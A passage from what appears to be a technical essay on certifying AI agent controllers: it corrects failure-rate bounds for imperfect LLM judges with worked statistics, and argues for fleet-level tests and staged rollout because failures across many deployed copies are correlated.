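Testers have to estimate the two rates from runs that people have labelled. Feng and colleagues lower the threshold to allow for the uncertainty in these estimates. They claim in their abstract that the error probability is controlled for any sample size, but their theorem adds error terms that disappear only as the numbers of labelled failures and successes grow. These terms matter when failures are rare. Suppose people label 100 runs of the agent that fails 4% of the time. There is a 12% chance that the sample contains at least one failure and the judge catches every one. The method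 then estimates a TPR of 1 and makes no allowance for uncertainty about it. If the judge alone labels 10,000 further runs, the agent will then almost certainly pass, so the chance of a false certificate is at least about 12%, not the intended 5%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be poor for rare failures, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a remedy.

The judge flags at least TPR × p of all runs, so p is at most the flagged share divided by TPR. The tester takes an upper bound on the flagged share and a lower bound on TPR, using half of δ for each. If the judge caught 50 of 100 known failures, the lower bound on its TPR is 39.8%. If it flagged 20 of 1,000 runs, the upper bound on the flagged share is 3.07%. The failure probability is then at most 7.7%.

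With this method, a good judge needs few extra runs. If it catches all of 72 known failures, its TPR is at least 95%, and 387 runs without a flag then certify α = 0.01, compared with 299 for a perfect judge. But the 72 failures are hard to collect. If the agent fails in 1% of runs, people would have to label about 7,200 runs to find them, when 299 clean runs labelled by people would have been enough for the certificate. A judge therefore saves work only if failures are available from elsewhere, such as older versions of the agent or deliberately planted faults. These have to be as hard to spot as the agent's own failures. In Mohammadi's test, the same judge caught every fault of some kinds and fewer than one in five of another, so its overall TPR depends on the mix of faults.

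Other corrections aim for an accurate estimate rather than a guaranteed bound. Prediction-powered inference starts from the share of runs that the judge flags in a large set, then adds the average difference between human and judge labels in a small one. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure probability and the judge's error rates together, and restrict the error rates to plausible ranges. A version that estimates them separately by how confident the judge is had a mean squared error up to about 30% lower than the best alternative. But the ranges are 75% intervals, so they will often exclude the true rates. Shen and colleagues accept the resulting bias in return for less random error, which suits tracking an agent's progress better than certifying it.

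A certificate that relies on a judge should name the judge, report how many known failures the judge caught and where those failures came from, and give the corrected bound.

### Copies that fail together

A certificate for one firm also leaves out what happens across many firms. In each column of the table, a vendor has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of insolvency per year.

| | Independent failures | Recession in 2% of years, half of all firms fail | Shared fault in 1% of years, all firms fail |
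|---|---|---|---|
| Average insolvencies per year | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a year with none | 0.004% | 98% | 99% |
| Chance of 100 or more in one year | below 10⁻⁶⁰ | 2% | 1% |

A supplier that gives credit to all these firms can plan for ten bankruptcies a year, but 500 at once would probably ruin it too.

Even weak dependence matters when there are many copies. For N firms with failure probability p and a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the variance of the number of failures is

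N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

Raising ρ from 0 to 0.01, a change too small to notice by comparing two firms, increases the standard deviation for 1,000 firms from 3.1 to 10.4.

The usual test can't detect any of this because it draws a new situation for every run, so each run represents one firm in its own year. To measure simultaneous failures, a tester has to simulate all the firms in the same year, with the same economy, the same language model behind the controller and the same revision. The guardrail then applies to the whole fleet, and might require that no more than 50 of the 1,000 firms become insolvent in one year. Certifying this at α = 0.01 takes 299 simulated fleet-years with no violations, or 299,000 firm-years. The vendor in the recession column would fail this test with probability 99.8%.

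A certificate for a widely sold controller should include such a fleet statement and list what the copies have in common. Shared revisions deserve particular attention because, as Krentsel and colleagues point out, automatic deployment can spread one wrongly accepted change to many users before anyone sees its effects. They recommend releasing a change first to a small group, then gradually to everyone else. If 50 of the 1,000 firms receive a revision a month early and a fatal fault appears within that month, the vendor loses at most 50 customers to it.

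Gradual release doesn't protect against a fault that appears only in a recession, because by then every firm is using the revision. The vendor could keep some customers on a different controller. But Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, so the vendor would have to test both controllers in the same simulated recessions.
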